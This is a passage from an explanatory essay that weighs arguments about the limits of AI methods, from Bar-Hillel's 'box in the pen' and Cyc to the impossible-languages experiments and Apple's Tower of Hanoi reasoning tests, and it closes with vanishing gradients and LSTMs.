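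LeCun's slide gives no value for $e$, and one would be hard to measure for ordinary prose, where many different continuations are acceptable. Hou and colleagues could measure error rates because their tasks have a single right output. But those rates describe models working without tools, so they would be a poor guide to an agent that can run its code and see it fail. An input measured on one kind of system or task can mislead as badly as an invented one when applied to another. Some inputs are also more reliable than others. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that different ways of analysing METR's data changed the doubling time by less than 10%, while a systematic error in the human completion times could make the horizons themselves too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. A forecast that uses the growth rate is therefore more reliable than a claim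 that depends on the exact horizon.

A formula also needs a stated range over which it holds. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a rough model in which earlier errors make later ones more likely, so that the chance of failure at step $t$ is about $q(1+c)^{t-1}$. It warns that nobody has fitted $q$ and $c$ to data and that the formula holds only while the result is below one. With $q = 1\%$ and $c = 0.05$, the result first exceeds one at step 96, where it is 103%, so the formula cannot be used to predict what happens after 1,000 steps.

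Suppose a company wants to let an agent make payments that can't be reversed. Over many thousands of trial payments, the agent sends one in 1,000 to the wrong account, and the errors show no sign of clustering. LeCun's formula then gives a 36.8% chance of no mistakes in a month with 1,000 payments. The company has measured the error rate, checked the errors for independence and knows that it can't undo a mistake, so it has good reason not to use this agent without a further check. If it added that check or replaced the model, it would need to take new measurements and redo the calculation.

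## Arguments that a necessary ingredient is missing

Many critics of an approach offer neither a theorem nor a calculation. They name something that the task needs, such as common sense or a grasp of cause and effect, and argue that the approach doesn't have it. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Task $T$ requires ingredient $X$.
2. Systems in approach $A$ lack $X$ and cannot acquire it.
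3. Therefore no system in $A$ can do $T$.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. But the first may be false, because a machine can do a task differently from people. A shop assistant needs to understand money to give the right change, but a vending machine doesn't. The second premise claims both that $X$ is missing and that it cannot be acquired, and critics often give evidence only that it is missing. A test can show that a present system lacks $X$, but the second claim also covers every larger, modified or differently trained system. GPT-2 couldn't add three and five, but GPT-3, a larger model of the same kind, could.

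If a system in $A$ does $T$ after all, at least one premise is false. Either the system acquired $X$ or $T$ never required it, and we can't tell which from the success alone. This is why people who agree about what a system can do may still argue about whether it "really" has common sense.

### The box in the pen

In 1952 Yehoshua Bar-Hillel was probably the only person who spent more than half of his working time on machine translation. He estimated that by the end of 1958 the field had the equivalent of 200 to 250 full-time workers and a budget of about $3 million a year. After touring the main American research centres, he advised them in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960) to give up their main goal of fully automatic, high-quality translation, meaning output as good as an experienced translator's without human correction. He believed he had an "almost full-fledged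 demonstration" that this was unattainable, "not only in the near future but altogether".

*A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), a short appendix, presents a passage in which a little boy, John, looks for his toy box and finally finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a writing instrument or an enclosure where small children play, and a translator into French must choose between them, because *plume* means only the first. Every competent reader chooses the playpen. Bar-Hillel claimed that no "existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to do the same.

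Bar-Hillel was arguing against Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum started much of the research. Weaver thought one could settle the meaning of an ambiguous word by looking at enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel replied that this works for intelligent readers because they know things the text leaves out. John's story doesn't mention that a toy box is larger than a writing pen and smaller than a playpen, but readers know it. Counting neighbouring words doesn't help either, since "The pen was in the inkstand" and "The inkstand was in the pen" contain the same words but need different translations of "pen".

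When his colleagues asked why they couldn't give the machine this knowledge, Bar-Hillel answered that the machine would need a "universal encyclopedia", an idea he called "utterly chimerical". His reason was that people know, in a sense, infinitely many facts. Anyone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People infer these facts when they need them rather than storing them. He accepted that one could imagine a machine that made the same inferences, but said there was "no serious proposal" for building one.

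Bar-Hillel was right that translation requires knowledge of the world, which many of his colleagues had underestimated. His premise that the number of facts is infinite is much weaker. It shows that no machine could store every fact separately, but as he pointed out, people can't either. If a finite stock of knowledge and an ability to draw inferences are enough for a person, they might be enough for a machine. The argument then depends entirely on nobody in 1960 having a serious proposal for giving a machine both.

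Bar-Hillel also assumed that somebody would have to put the encyclopedia into the machine. People constantly write about putting things into other things, so a language model picks up much of this knowledge while it learns to predict text, and no engineer has to enter the size of a playpen. The idea of a machine that learns from examples already existed when Bar-Hillel wrote, since Rosenblatt was training perceptrons, but by "imaginable program" Bar-Hillel seems to have meant a program whose rules and facts people would write themselves.

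In some passages, Bar-Hillel says only that high-quality automatic translation won't come "in the foreseeable future". Navigli's review, *Is Word Sense Disambiguation Dead in the LLM Era?* (2026), reports that programs for choosing the right meaning of a word struggled to reach 70% accuracy until neural networks improved them in the mid-2010s. So this more cautious claim was right for about half a century. Bar-Hillel's practical advice, to let a machine produce a draft and a person correct it, didn't depend on the stronger claim.

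### How well models choose meanings now

The February 2026 blog post *Language models imply world models*, on The Universe of Discourse, tests the language model Claude on Bar-Hillel's sentence. Claude answered that "pen" meant a playpen or an animal pen, "since a box wouldn't fit inside a writing pen". The example is famous and was probably in Claude's training data, so the blogger also asked what "suit" means in "what suit was the king". Claude answered that it meant a playing card's suit.

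In *Do Large Language Models Understand Word Senses?*, Meconi, Stirpe and colleagues (2025) tested this ability by giving models a sentence, a word from it and the word's dictionary definitions, and asking for the definition that fitted. On a sample of 400 words, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 82.5% and a human expert 91.25%. A second expert judged 25 of the model's 70 mistakes to be serious and blamed the rest on very fine distinctions in the dictionary. The human made 35 mistakes, of which two were serious. When two models explained the words freely instead of picking a definition, their explanations were right up to 98% of the time.

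Rare meanings cause the most trouble. GPT-4o scored 45.6% on a set of difficult cases that all the specialised programs had got wrong. Navigli describes a translation test made up of ambiguous words, on which the earlier GPT-4 gave a suitable translation about 70% of the time, and about 60% in some languages. Its mistakes tended to involve the less common meanings. In another test, researchers replaced the ambiguous word with an invented one, leaving only the context to indicate the meaning, and GPT-4's accuracy fell to about 56%. Models have improved much since then, so these scores are a poor guide to how much difficulty remains, but they are enough to refute the claim about every imaginable program.

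They also support a warning Bar-Hillel gave in the same survey. Some groups wanted a program to print the most frequent translation of any word it couldn't resolve. He objected that the result would read smoothly while some of its sentences were wrong, and that readers couldn't tell which. Models that fall back on the common meaning of a word make this kind of mistake.

Bar-Hillel also warned against extrapolating from early progress. His example is a 20-word Russian sentence in which seven or eight words have only one possible English translation and the rest have several, which by his estimate gives a few tens of thousands of combinations. A program that settles 16 of the words and leaves three options for each of the other four reduces the number to $3^4 = 81$. The four remaining words are the hard ones, so more work remains than this reduction suggests. Bar-Hillel expected the last fifth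 of the problem to take many times the effort of the rest, which fits the history. He also expected a few per cent to remain "beyond the reach of every conceivable effort", but he had no way of knowing that.

### Cyc and entering knowledge by hand

The American computer scientist Douglas Lenat tried to build the encyclopedia that Bar-Hillel had dismissed. He started the project, called Cyc (from "encyclopedia"), in 1984 and worked on it until his death in 2023. His staff wrote everyday knowledge as statements in formal logic, from which a program could derive others. This was a sensible answer to the premise about infinity, because if Cyc contains the rule that a container must be larger than its contents, nobody has to enter a separate fact for every box and every pen. Yet according to the post on The Universe of Discourse, people still considered the project chimerical when Lenat died.

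Cyc's record supports a narrower claim than Bar-Hillel's, namely that people can't give a machine enough common sense by entering it by hand at a feasible cost. Its failure is stronger evidence than most because a committed team pursued the method for four decades, and a project of that size probably would have succeeded if it could have. However, forty years of work on one project is weaker evidence than many independent attempts would be. The failure also doesn't show whether the team entered too few facts or whether formal logic is a bad medium for everyday knowledge, in which nearly every rule has exceptions.

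Research on word meanings provides more independent evidence, because different groups working on a smaller task ran into the same obstacle as Cyc. Navigli reports that the hand-written rules of the 1970s and 1980s were expensive, incomplete and prone to break on new examples, a problem researchers called the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Hand-made resources were still useful as a supplement, since several of the neural programs that later passed 80% accuracy drew on WordNet, a dictionary database compiled by hand. The narrower claim is therefore well supported for knowledge entered *only* by hand.

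In 2010 someone could easily have made the mistake of citing Cyc as proof that computers will never have common sense, inferring that they couldn't get it because they didn't have it yet. Cyc's failure had little bearing on methods that didn't require anyone to write the facts down, because it tested only one way of giving computers common sense.

### Meaning and grounding

Bender and Koller make an argument of the same form about meaning, in the paper that tested GPT-2 on "Three plus five equals". For them, the missing ingredient is grounding, a connection between words and the things they refer to. They imagine two people on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns to predict the replies, but it has never seen anything the messages are about. It then cuts the cable and impersonates one of the islanders.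 It manages small talk, but then the other islander writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to defend herself with some sticks. Bender and Koller hold that the octopus can't give useful advice, because it doesn't know what bears and sticks are.

Guerzhoy finds two arguments here. One is a prediction that ungrounded systems will have no model of the world and will therefore make mistakes about it. The other is a conceptual claim that a task using only the form of language "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning". If meaning is defined as a relation between words and something outside the text, a system trained only on text more or less has to lack it. This makes the second premise secure but the first doubtful, because it's no longer obvious which tasks require meaning in this sense. Arithmetic was supposed to be one of them, and GPT-3 learned it from text. Bender and Koller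 also left open that a system trained on pictures, or on computer code together with its results, could learn meaning, so their argument doesn't cover the many current models that have such training.

The phrase "stochastic parrot" is often used to claim that language models can only reproduce superficial patterns in their training text. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, tested this by describing invented languages whose rules conflict with the usual patterns of written text, without giving sample sentences. A system that could only continue familiar word sequences would have drifted back towards ordinary language. They collected 50 outputs for each rule from each of five models, counting one model twice because it was tested with and without a chain of thought. Each rule was clearly followed by at least one model, and some translations matched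 the answer key exactly.

Performance varied a lot, and the model with the least extra training after text prediction showed weaker effects. But the strong claim is about all language models, so a few clear successes are enough to refute it. Zimmerman and colleagues call their result an existence proof that models can form abstractions, and don't claim that the models understand as people do.

### Cause and effect

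Pearl's argument about interventions starts from solid mathematics. Suppose a record shows that two switches, $X$ and $Y$, are always in the same position, and that each is up half the time. Perhaps $X$ controls $Y$. Then anyone who pushes $X$ up will find $Y$ up as well. Or perhaps $Y$ controls $X$, and then forcing $X$ up by hand has no effect on $Y$, which is still up only half the time. Both arrangements produce the same record:

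| | Chance that $Y$ is up when the record shows $X$ up | Chance that $Y$ is up after someone forces $X$ up |
|---|---|---|
| $X$ controls $Y$ | 100% | 100% |
| $Y$ controls $X$ | 100% | 50% |

A learner can't determine which arrangement is the real one from any amount of this kind of data. The theorem is correct, but a critic can't use it to show that language models are unable to learn about causes, because its premise doesn't describe what they learn from. Even a model that only observes text and never acts learns from many reports by people who did act, such as laboratory results, repair manuals and complaints that pushing $X$ did nothing. A sentence like "I forced $X$ up and $Y$ stayed down" contains the information missing from the record of switch positions. An agent can also intervene for itself by changing a line of code and running the program again. The theorem still applies where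 nobody has done the relevant experiment or written about it.

LeCun argues that human-level intelligence needs a world model, and that language models will fall short of it because they lack one. A post on The Universe of Discourse starts from a similar premise, that coherent speech plausibly requires a model of much of the world, and concludes that Claude probably has such a model because it speaks coherently. For tasks that language models already do, the blogger has the better starting point, since we can observe Claude's answers but have to infer what it lacks internally. The blogger's argument doesn't apply to tasks that no language model has done. If coherent speech doesn't need a world model, the argument also fails for tasks that language models have done.

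### The impossible-languages experiment

Chomsky and two co-authors made several arguments of this kind in a 2023 newspaper essay. One is that programs like ChatGPT can't explain the rules of English syntax, and so may well misread "John is too stubborn to talk to" as meaning that John won't talk to anyone. The correct reading is that nobody can reason with John. The supposedly missing ingredient is the ability to explain the rules, but this is clearly not necessary, because most English speakers understand the sentence at once and couldn't explain the rule behind it.

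Another argument in the essay is stranger, because the missing ingredient is one that limits a learner. Quanta Magazine (2025) summarises it as the claim that language models are irrelevant to linguistics because they learn too well. Many linguists believe that children can acquire only languages with certain kinds of grammar. For example, to turn "The man who is tall is happy" into a question, English speakers move the second "is", which belongs to the main clause. No child seems to try the simpler rule of moving the first. These linguists infer that human grammar depends on phrases and clauses, and that a language whose rules depended on counting words would be impossible for people to acquire. Chomsky and his co-authors wrote that language models are "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible", and Chomsky added in an interview that this "can't be modified".

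In *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) tested the claim experimentally. They altered English text to produce impossible languages. In some they shuffled the words of each sentence, at random or by a fixed rule, and in others they reversed all or part of the sentence. A third group had a rule that required counting words. In its control version, a marker for singular or plural came right after the verb, as in "He clean S his very messy bookshelf", while in the impossible version it came four words later, as in "He clean his very messy bookshelf S". For each language, they trained five small GPT-2 models from scratch with different random starting points.

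They compared the languages by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts new text. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely options. In the shuffled group, ordinary English had the lowest perplexity throughout training and random shuffles had the highest. The reversed languages were much closer in perplexity to their control, and the differences in the counting group were very small. When tested only on the markers, the models predicted them best in the natural position, but they still learned the counting rules to a considerable extent. The experiment therefore contradicts the claim that models treat all languages alike, at least for GPT-2, but it doesn't show that any of the languages is impossible for GPT-2 to learn.

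The random shuffles are the least informative case. Even a perfect learner will predict words whose order follows no rule worse than it predicts ordinary sentences, so a higher perplexity there reveals nothing about the learner's inductive bias. Hunter (2024), in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*, raises a more serious problem with the counting languages. A marker that directly follows the verb is in effect zero words away from it, so the control rule depends on phrases no more than the impossible one does. The experiment therefore compares short distances with longer ones, but the linguists' claim was about phrases versus distances.

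*Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (Leivada, Montero and colleagues, 2025) objects that the ranking of the languages is arbitrary, since nobody has a solid theory of what is impossible in human grammar. The criticism is fair, but it applies at least as much to Chomsky's claim, which needs the same theory. *When transformers learn "impossible" languages, what do they learn?* (Janarthan, Haley and Goldwater, 2026) adds that most of this research relies on perplexity and speed of learning, and seldom directly tests the linguistic abilities that might explain why people don't have such languages.

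The results also turned out to be fragile. Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, used the same method on nine languages, with six alterations of each. The real language was easier for GPT-2 in only 28 of the 54 cases, which is about chance. It was easier in eight of nine cases for one kind of shuffle, but in only two of nine for fully reversed sentences. Ziv and colleagues split text into tokens differently and changed some training settings. They acknowledge that these choices could have changed the results, but argue that a real preference for human languages shouldn't disappear when a setting changes.

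Size also matters. In *Scaling Makes It Possible*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much higher a model's perplexity is on an altered language than on its control.

| Alteration of English | GPT-2 (small) | Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights | Qwen 2.5, 14 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| New random shuffle for every sentence | 84% | 92% | 39% |
| Fixed shuffle for each sentence length | 58% | 37% | 17% |
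| Part of each sentence reversed | 10% | 7% | 3% |
| Verb marker four words late | 33% | 13% | 1% |

For reversed sentences and late markers, the largest model shows almost no preference for natural English, roughly as Chomsky said. But the larger models had already trained on trillions of tokens before Jia and colleagues gave them the altered languages. A model that has already learned English well can learn "English with the markers moved" as a small change, much as an adult learns a word game. Nobody has shown that a model of this size, trained from scratch, would learn the impossible languages as easily as English.

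Chomsky's claim is too absolute, since small models do prefer English to many altered versions of it. However, Kallini and colleagues have not shown a reliable preference for human languages in general. The commentary *A promise of LLMs* describes the preference as weaker in models than in people, and notes that children will change a language that breaks the usual patterns until it fits them. The "can't be modified" part of the claim has the least support. *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible natural languages* (Kallini and Potts, 2025) proposes weakening a model's nearly perfect memory for long passages, which might push it towards the short-range patterns typical of human languages. Kallini and Potts have not yet reported whether this works, but it is a specific change that researchers can try.

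Even if Chomsky were right, his argument would imply only that language models don't explain why human languages are the way they are. The models could still use language well, because being able to learn more languages than people can doesn't make a learner worse at English.

### A list of supposed limits, checked

The research group AI Impacts compiled *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* from works published between 1988 and 2019. It lists six capacities that critics thought were necessary for human-level AI and difficult or impossible to engineer with the methods of the time. AI Impacts took no position on the arguments, and noted that one can respond either that a capacity isn't necessary or that the methods can produce it.

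| Capacity | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Transfer of learning to other tasks | Reached: GPT-4o matched programs built to choose word meanings, without special training for it |
| Hierarchical structure | Reached in practice: agents write working software, which consists of instructions nested inside one another |
| Abstract symbolic rules | Reached with a checker: the proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Alpöge and Claude, which Williams describes, obeys the rules of Lean throughout. Without tools, models tested in 2025 still failed at long runs of simple steps |
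| Common sense in language and new situations | Largely reached in text, with weaknesses on rare meanings |
| Combining known parts in new ways | Reached, but unevenly, as in the tests with invented languages |
| Rich, flexible causal models | Partly reached: agents repair software, which involves working out what a change will do. Critics set no test for "rich" |

AI Impacts already counted reinforcement learning among "current methods", so the critics can't defend their claims by pointing out that later systems use it. However, the table doesn't refute the overall conclusion, because AI Impacts defined human-level AI as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A system could have all six capacities to some degree and still fall short of that.

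The list also includes Marcus's 2018 complaint that deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, needs too much data. That is still true. Llama 3.2 trained on about 9 trillion tokens. The text collection that Kallini and colleagues started from, which imitates what an English-speaking child hears, has about 100 million words in its full version, so Llama 3.2 had tens of thousands of times as much text. The ability to learn from little data is still largely missing, but developers got a long way without it because they had the data. The argument could still succeed for tasks where data are scarce.

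### "I cannot see how it would"

Critics often defend the claim that an approach *cannot* acquire an ingredient by pointing out that nobody knows how it would. Bar-Hillel did this when he wrote that there was no serious proposal for machine inference. Bayes' rule shows why such evidence is usually weak. Nobody would know how to do it if it were impossible, but the same would be true if it were possible and the method were still undiscovered.

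In 1960 a few hundred people had worked on machine translation for less than a decade. Suppose a field that small and young had a 95% chance of missing a method that existed. The likelihood ratio is then 1 / 0.95, or about 1.05, which raises the probability of Bar-Hillel's claim from 50% to 51%. If thousands of capable people had searched for fifty years and understood the problem well, the chance of missing an existing method might be 50%. The ratio would then be 2, and the probability would rise from 50% to 67%.

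Trained networks make this kind of evidence even weaker, because their builders don't need to know how the task can be done. Nobody told GPT-2 how to place a marker four words after a verb. To find out how it did this, Kallini and colleagues ran the trained network on a sentence with a singular subject, replaced some of its internal values with those from the plural version, and checked whether the predicted marker changed. They repeated this at every layer and word position, which let them trace the information from the subject to the place just before the marker. When researchers need an experiment to learn how a network does something it already does, their failure to imagine a mechanism beforehand is weak evidence that none could exist.

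The evidence is stronger when a critic can identify the obstacle and what would remove it, as Kraus and colleagues did with their signpost tokens. A critic who says only that a model lacks "real understanding" hasn't identified anything that engineers could remove or that others could test.

Bar-Hillel's survey does contain a testable challenge. He offered to find Russian sentences, in print if necessary, that any translation program proposed in the near future would turn into gibberish or, worse, into a meaningful but wrong translation. This didn't depend on what he could imagine, and anyone with a program could have tested it. The set of hard cases on which GPT-4o scored 45.6% is similar, since its compilers collected the examples that every specialised program had got wrong. A critic who publishes such a set before the next model appears makes a claim about that model that could turn out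 to be wrong.

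## What a failed experiment shows

A set of hard cases that a critic publishes in advance is a fair test, but a system can fail it for reasons unrelated to its central idea. A trial tests one version of the idea, at one size, with particular settings, data and hardware, and researchers use a particular measurement to judge whether it succeeded. Any of these could be the reason a trial fails.

### How much one failure counts

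Suppose that a laboratory gives an approach a 30% chance of being viable, meaning that some affordable version of it would do the task. If the approach isn't viable, a trial of it will fail 99% of the time. (The other 1% allows for false successes, for example when the test answers have leaked into the training data.) Let $f$ be the chance that the trial fails even though the approach is viable. Bayes' rule then gives

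$$P(\text{viable after a failure}) = \frac{0.3f}{0.3f + 0.7 \times 0.99}.$$

If $f$ is 80%, this is 0.24 / 0.933, so the failure lowers the estimate from 30% to only about 26%. If $f$ is 10%, this is 0.03 / 0.723, so the estimate falls to about 4%.

The chance that a viable approach fails the trial, $f$, depends on everything in the trial apart from the idea. Suppose a viable approach passes if and only if the size, settings, data, hardware and measurement are all good enough, and each independently has a 72% chance of being good enough. The approach then has a $0.72^5$, or about 19%, chance of passing, so $f$ is about 81%. To get $f$ down to 10%, each of the five chances would have to be about 98%.

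A success in the weaker trial would be much more informative than a failure. With $f$ at 80%, a viable approach passes 20% of the time and a non-viable one 1% of the time, so a success raises the estimate from 30% to about 90%. It can therefore make sense to run a cheap trial that will probably fail, as long as nobody treats the failure as proof that the approach won't work.

### Apple's four puzzles

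A well-known failed test comes from Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025), which gave reasoning models four puzzles. The researchers chose puzzles because they could raise the difficulty without changing the rules and use a program to check every move.

In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks this takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves. In River Crossing, a group of actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The other two puzzles were Blocks World, in which the player rearranges stacks of blocks, and Checkers Jumping, which Pushkin and Abbé later used.

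The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. Each had 25 attempts at every size of puzzle, and an attempt counted as a success only if every move was legal and the puzzle was solved. Ordinary language models did as well as reasoning models or better on easy puzzles. Reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and the success rates of both kinds fell to almost zero on hard ones. This collapse began at seven or eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi, which take 127 and 255 moves. It began at much shorter solutions in Checkers Jumping, with four pieces of each colour (24 moves), and in River Crossing, with three pairs of people (11 moves).

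Two further results surprised Shojaee and colleagues. As the puzzles approached the difficulty at which the models' accuracy collapsed, the models wrote shorter chains of thought, although most of their 64,000-token allowance was unused. Putting a solution algorithm in the prompt also hardly helped. They concluded that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". Marcus drew a stronger conclusion in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM. He noted that Herbert Simon had solved the Tower of Hanoi with AI in 1957, and wrote that if models like Claude and o3 couldn't do it, their chances of reaching AGI seemed "truly remote".

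### Output limits and impossible puzzles

The most widely shared reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing. The Decoder reports that Lawsen never intended it as a genuine rebuttal. Some of its objections were still correct.

The clearest example is the River Crossing puzzle. The original tests included versions with six or more pairs and a boat that held three people, which have no solution. The scoring program counted every attempt at these as a failure, but even a perfect reasoner would have failed, so the results gave no information about the models. In a revised version of the paper, Shojaee and colleagues restricted the puzzle to fewer than six pairs. They replied that their main finding still held, since most models' accuracy had already collapsed at three pairs.

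Lawsen's other main objection was about the length of the answers. A move in the Tower of Hanoi takes about ten tokens to write, so 12 disks need about 41,000 tokens, which fits the allowance, but 13 need about 82,000, which doesn't. Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles with more than 12 disks. The token limit can't explain the collapse at eight disks, though, because that answer takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that the models deliberately stopped early, citing one model's statement that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". But stopping early would leave the list of moves unfinished, whereas Shojaee and colleagues found wrong moves, typically around move 40 with eight disks and within the first 100 moves with ten.

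Other researchers checked directly whether the length of the answers explained the failures. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the test with up to eight disks and a limit of 30,000 tokens, and no answer reached the limit. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, so that no single answer had to be long. The model still began to fail at about eight disks. Two copies of the model solving the puzzle together in a dialogue did worse, struggling with as few as four disks, mostly because they moved disks back and forth without making progress.

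On River Crossing, however, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini reliably solved the puzzle for 100 pairs with a four-seat boat. This requires little search, because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others over one pair at a time, so nobody has to leave their agent. That takes 197 crossings, all following the same pattern. The same model had great trouble with four or five pairs and three seats, where the solution is much shorter but few sequences of moves work. The number of moves was therefore a poor measure of difficulty. Shojaee and colleagues had noticed this too when Claude 3.7 Sonnet made over 100 correct moves in Tower of Hanoi with ten disks but failed by about the fourth move of River Crossing. They suspected that the models had seen few examples of River Crossing in training.

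### Reasoning, execution and tools

Lawsen also asked several models to write a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and in a small number of trials nearly all the programs were right. Lawrence Chan, who replied to the Apple paper in *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning*, asked why anyone should judge the language model alone when products like ChatGPT let it run code (quoted in The Decoder). Shojaee and colleagues answered that a teacher who sets an exam on integration already knows the answers and wants to see whether the student understands the method. They also pointed out that programs for these puzzles are well known and probably in the training data.

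Their answer defends the test well as a measure of what a model can do unaided. It also makes Lawsen's result weak evidence of reasoning, because a model could have memorised the program. But it doesn't show whether systems built on language models can do long, complicated work, since those systems have tools. Shojaee and colleagues tried to connect the two questions by asking how a model that can't reliably perform a series of steps could be expected to write complex code. Agents have since completed software tasks that take people days, so the puzzle results were a poor predictor of whether such systems could do long, complicated work.

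Sinha and colleagues attribute the failures to errors of execution. They think the models knew the right plan, because the models followed it correctly for many moves before making a mistake. This would also explain why supplying the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi made so little difference, since the models would already have known what to do. The result for Checkers Jumping is harder to interpret, because the algorithm that Shojaee and colleagues supplied was a search that tries possible moves and backs up from dead ends. Following that search step by step may be harder than finding the pattern in the solution.

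They also tried to rule out the objection that long answers fail because of random slips. They turned off the randomness in DeepSeek-R1's choice of tokens, and the model still collapsed. But a model that always picks its most probable token can still pick a wrong one, so the experiment removed chance variation but not errors.

### What later systems did with the same puzzles

In November 2025 a small model solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1 mini, which has no special training in reasoning. They gave it the winning strategy and asked for one move per call. For each move, they collected answers until one led all others by three votes. They threw out any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because such answers were often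 wrong.

If a single answer is right with probability $p$ and there is only one tempting wrong answer, a lead of $k$ votes picks the right one with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

With an error rate of one in 1,000 and $k = 3$, the vote picks a wrong move about once in a billion moves, so the chance of finishing all 20 disks is 99.9%. Voting works only if mistakes are rare on every move. Pushkin and Abbé found that Checkers Jumping does not meet this condition, but with their lookahead method GPT-5.2 solved the puzzle in 80% of attempts with 17 pieces of each colour, which takes 323 moves.

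These results show that language models can carry out a long series of exact steps. But people supplied the strategy and a program divided up the work, so the results don't refute the finding that a model working alone in a single answer breaks down. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) reports a more relevant test of that finding. Six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, attempted nine kinds of puzzle, and only complete, correct solutions counted. All the models solved the two easiest levels of the Tower of Hanoi, but only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 solved the fourth. In Checkers Jumping, GPT-5 Pro lasted longest, but every model had collapsed by the hardest levels. In River Crossing, GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro stayed reliable while the other models often collapsed.

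Utsho and colleagues take sudden collapse as a sign of pattern matching, because they expect a model with real algorithmic reasoning to get worse gradually. A collapse on the Tower of Hanoi can't support that inference, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. A solver that gets each move right 99% of the time would solve 73% of puzzles with five disks, 8% with eight and 0.6% with nine, even though its reasoning stays the same.

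The narrow claim in *The Illusion of Thinking* has therefore held up well. Reasoning models of 2025 could not reliably write out long solutions in one go, and newer ones still break down, though at different points. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also found the drop in effort near the collapse when they measured tokens per request, though not in their two-model dialogues. The results for impossible puzzles and for answers too long for the limit had to be discarded.

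Later results count against the broad conclusion about barriers to reasoning. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports that reasoning models won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad soon after the Apple paper came out, which is hard to reconcile with a barrier low enough to stop a model at eight disks. The article also describes later work at the Santa Fe Institute that found models solving visual puzzles through superficial shortcuts, so doubts about how they reason remain.

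The test never supported the broad conclusion well, because a system capable of general reasoning could easily fail it, which means $f$ was high. Marcus conceded in the same essay that many people make mistakes with eight disks, and no one concludes that those people can't reason. If a system capable of general reasoning would fail the test 80% of the time, a failure should lower the estimated probability that the system has this ability from 30% to about 26%, as in the weak trial above.

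### A failure whose cause researchers found

In the early 1990s, researchers working on recurrent networks ran into a much more informative failure. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries forward a set of numbers, its state, as a memory of what it has read. The state can in principle hold information for as long as necessary, but training could usually teach the networks to connect only events a few steps apart, and rarely events that were far apart.

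Yoshua Bengio, Patrice Simard and Paolo Frasconi explained why in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent Is Difficult* (1994). They reduced the problem to a simple task in which the first few items of a sequence determine the answer and the rest are noise. The network only had to remember one of two possibilities until the end. Training succeeded less often as the sequences grew longer.

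Training adjusts a weight according to the gradient, which measures how much a small change would affect the final error. For an early event to influence training, a small change in the state $h_1$ at the first step must have a noticeable effect on the state $h_T$ at the last. If the state is a single number, the chain rule of calculus gives that effect as a product with one factor for each step:

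$$\frac{\partial h_T}{\partial h_1} = \frac{\partial h_2}{\partial h_1} \times \frac{\partial h_3}{\partial h_2} \times \cdots \times \frac{\partial h_T}{\partial h_{T-1}}.$$

If every factor is 0.9, the product after 100 steps is about 0.00003, and the early event has practically no influence on training. If every factor is 1.1, the product is almost 14,000, and training becomes unstable.

Bengio and his co-authors showed why it was hard for the networks of the time to keep the factors close to 1. To protect a memory from noise, a network must shrink small disturbances at every step, which requires factors below 1. But those factors also shrink the gradient, so a network could hold a memory reliably or learn easily what to remember, but not both. Sepp Hochreiter had identified the vanishing gradient in his German diploma thesis in 1991.

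More computing power would not have helped much, because doubling the length of the sequence squares the product. At 200 steps with factors of 0.9, it is less than one billionth. The analysis did show what a better design had to change. In 1997 Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the long short-term memory, or LSTM, which adds a memory cell $c$ with the rule

$$c_t = c_{t-1} + i_t \, g_t.$$

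Here $g_t$ is new information and $i_t$ is a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that the network learns to control. Each step multiplies the old content by exactly 1, so the gradient along this path doesn't shrink. A closed gate keeps noise out, so the cell no longer needs to shrink disturbances. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber reported that LSTMs could learn connections across more than 1,000 steps. A later version multiplies the old content by a second gate so that the cell can forget. Even if that gate stays at 0.999, only about 37% of the signal is left after 1,000 steps.

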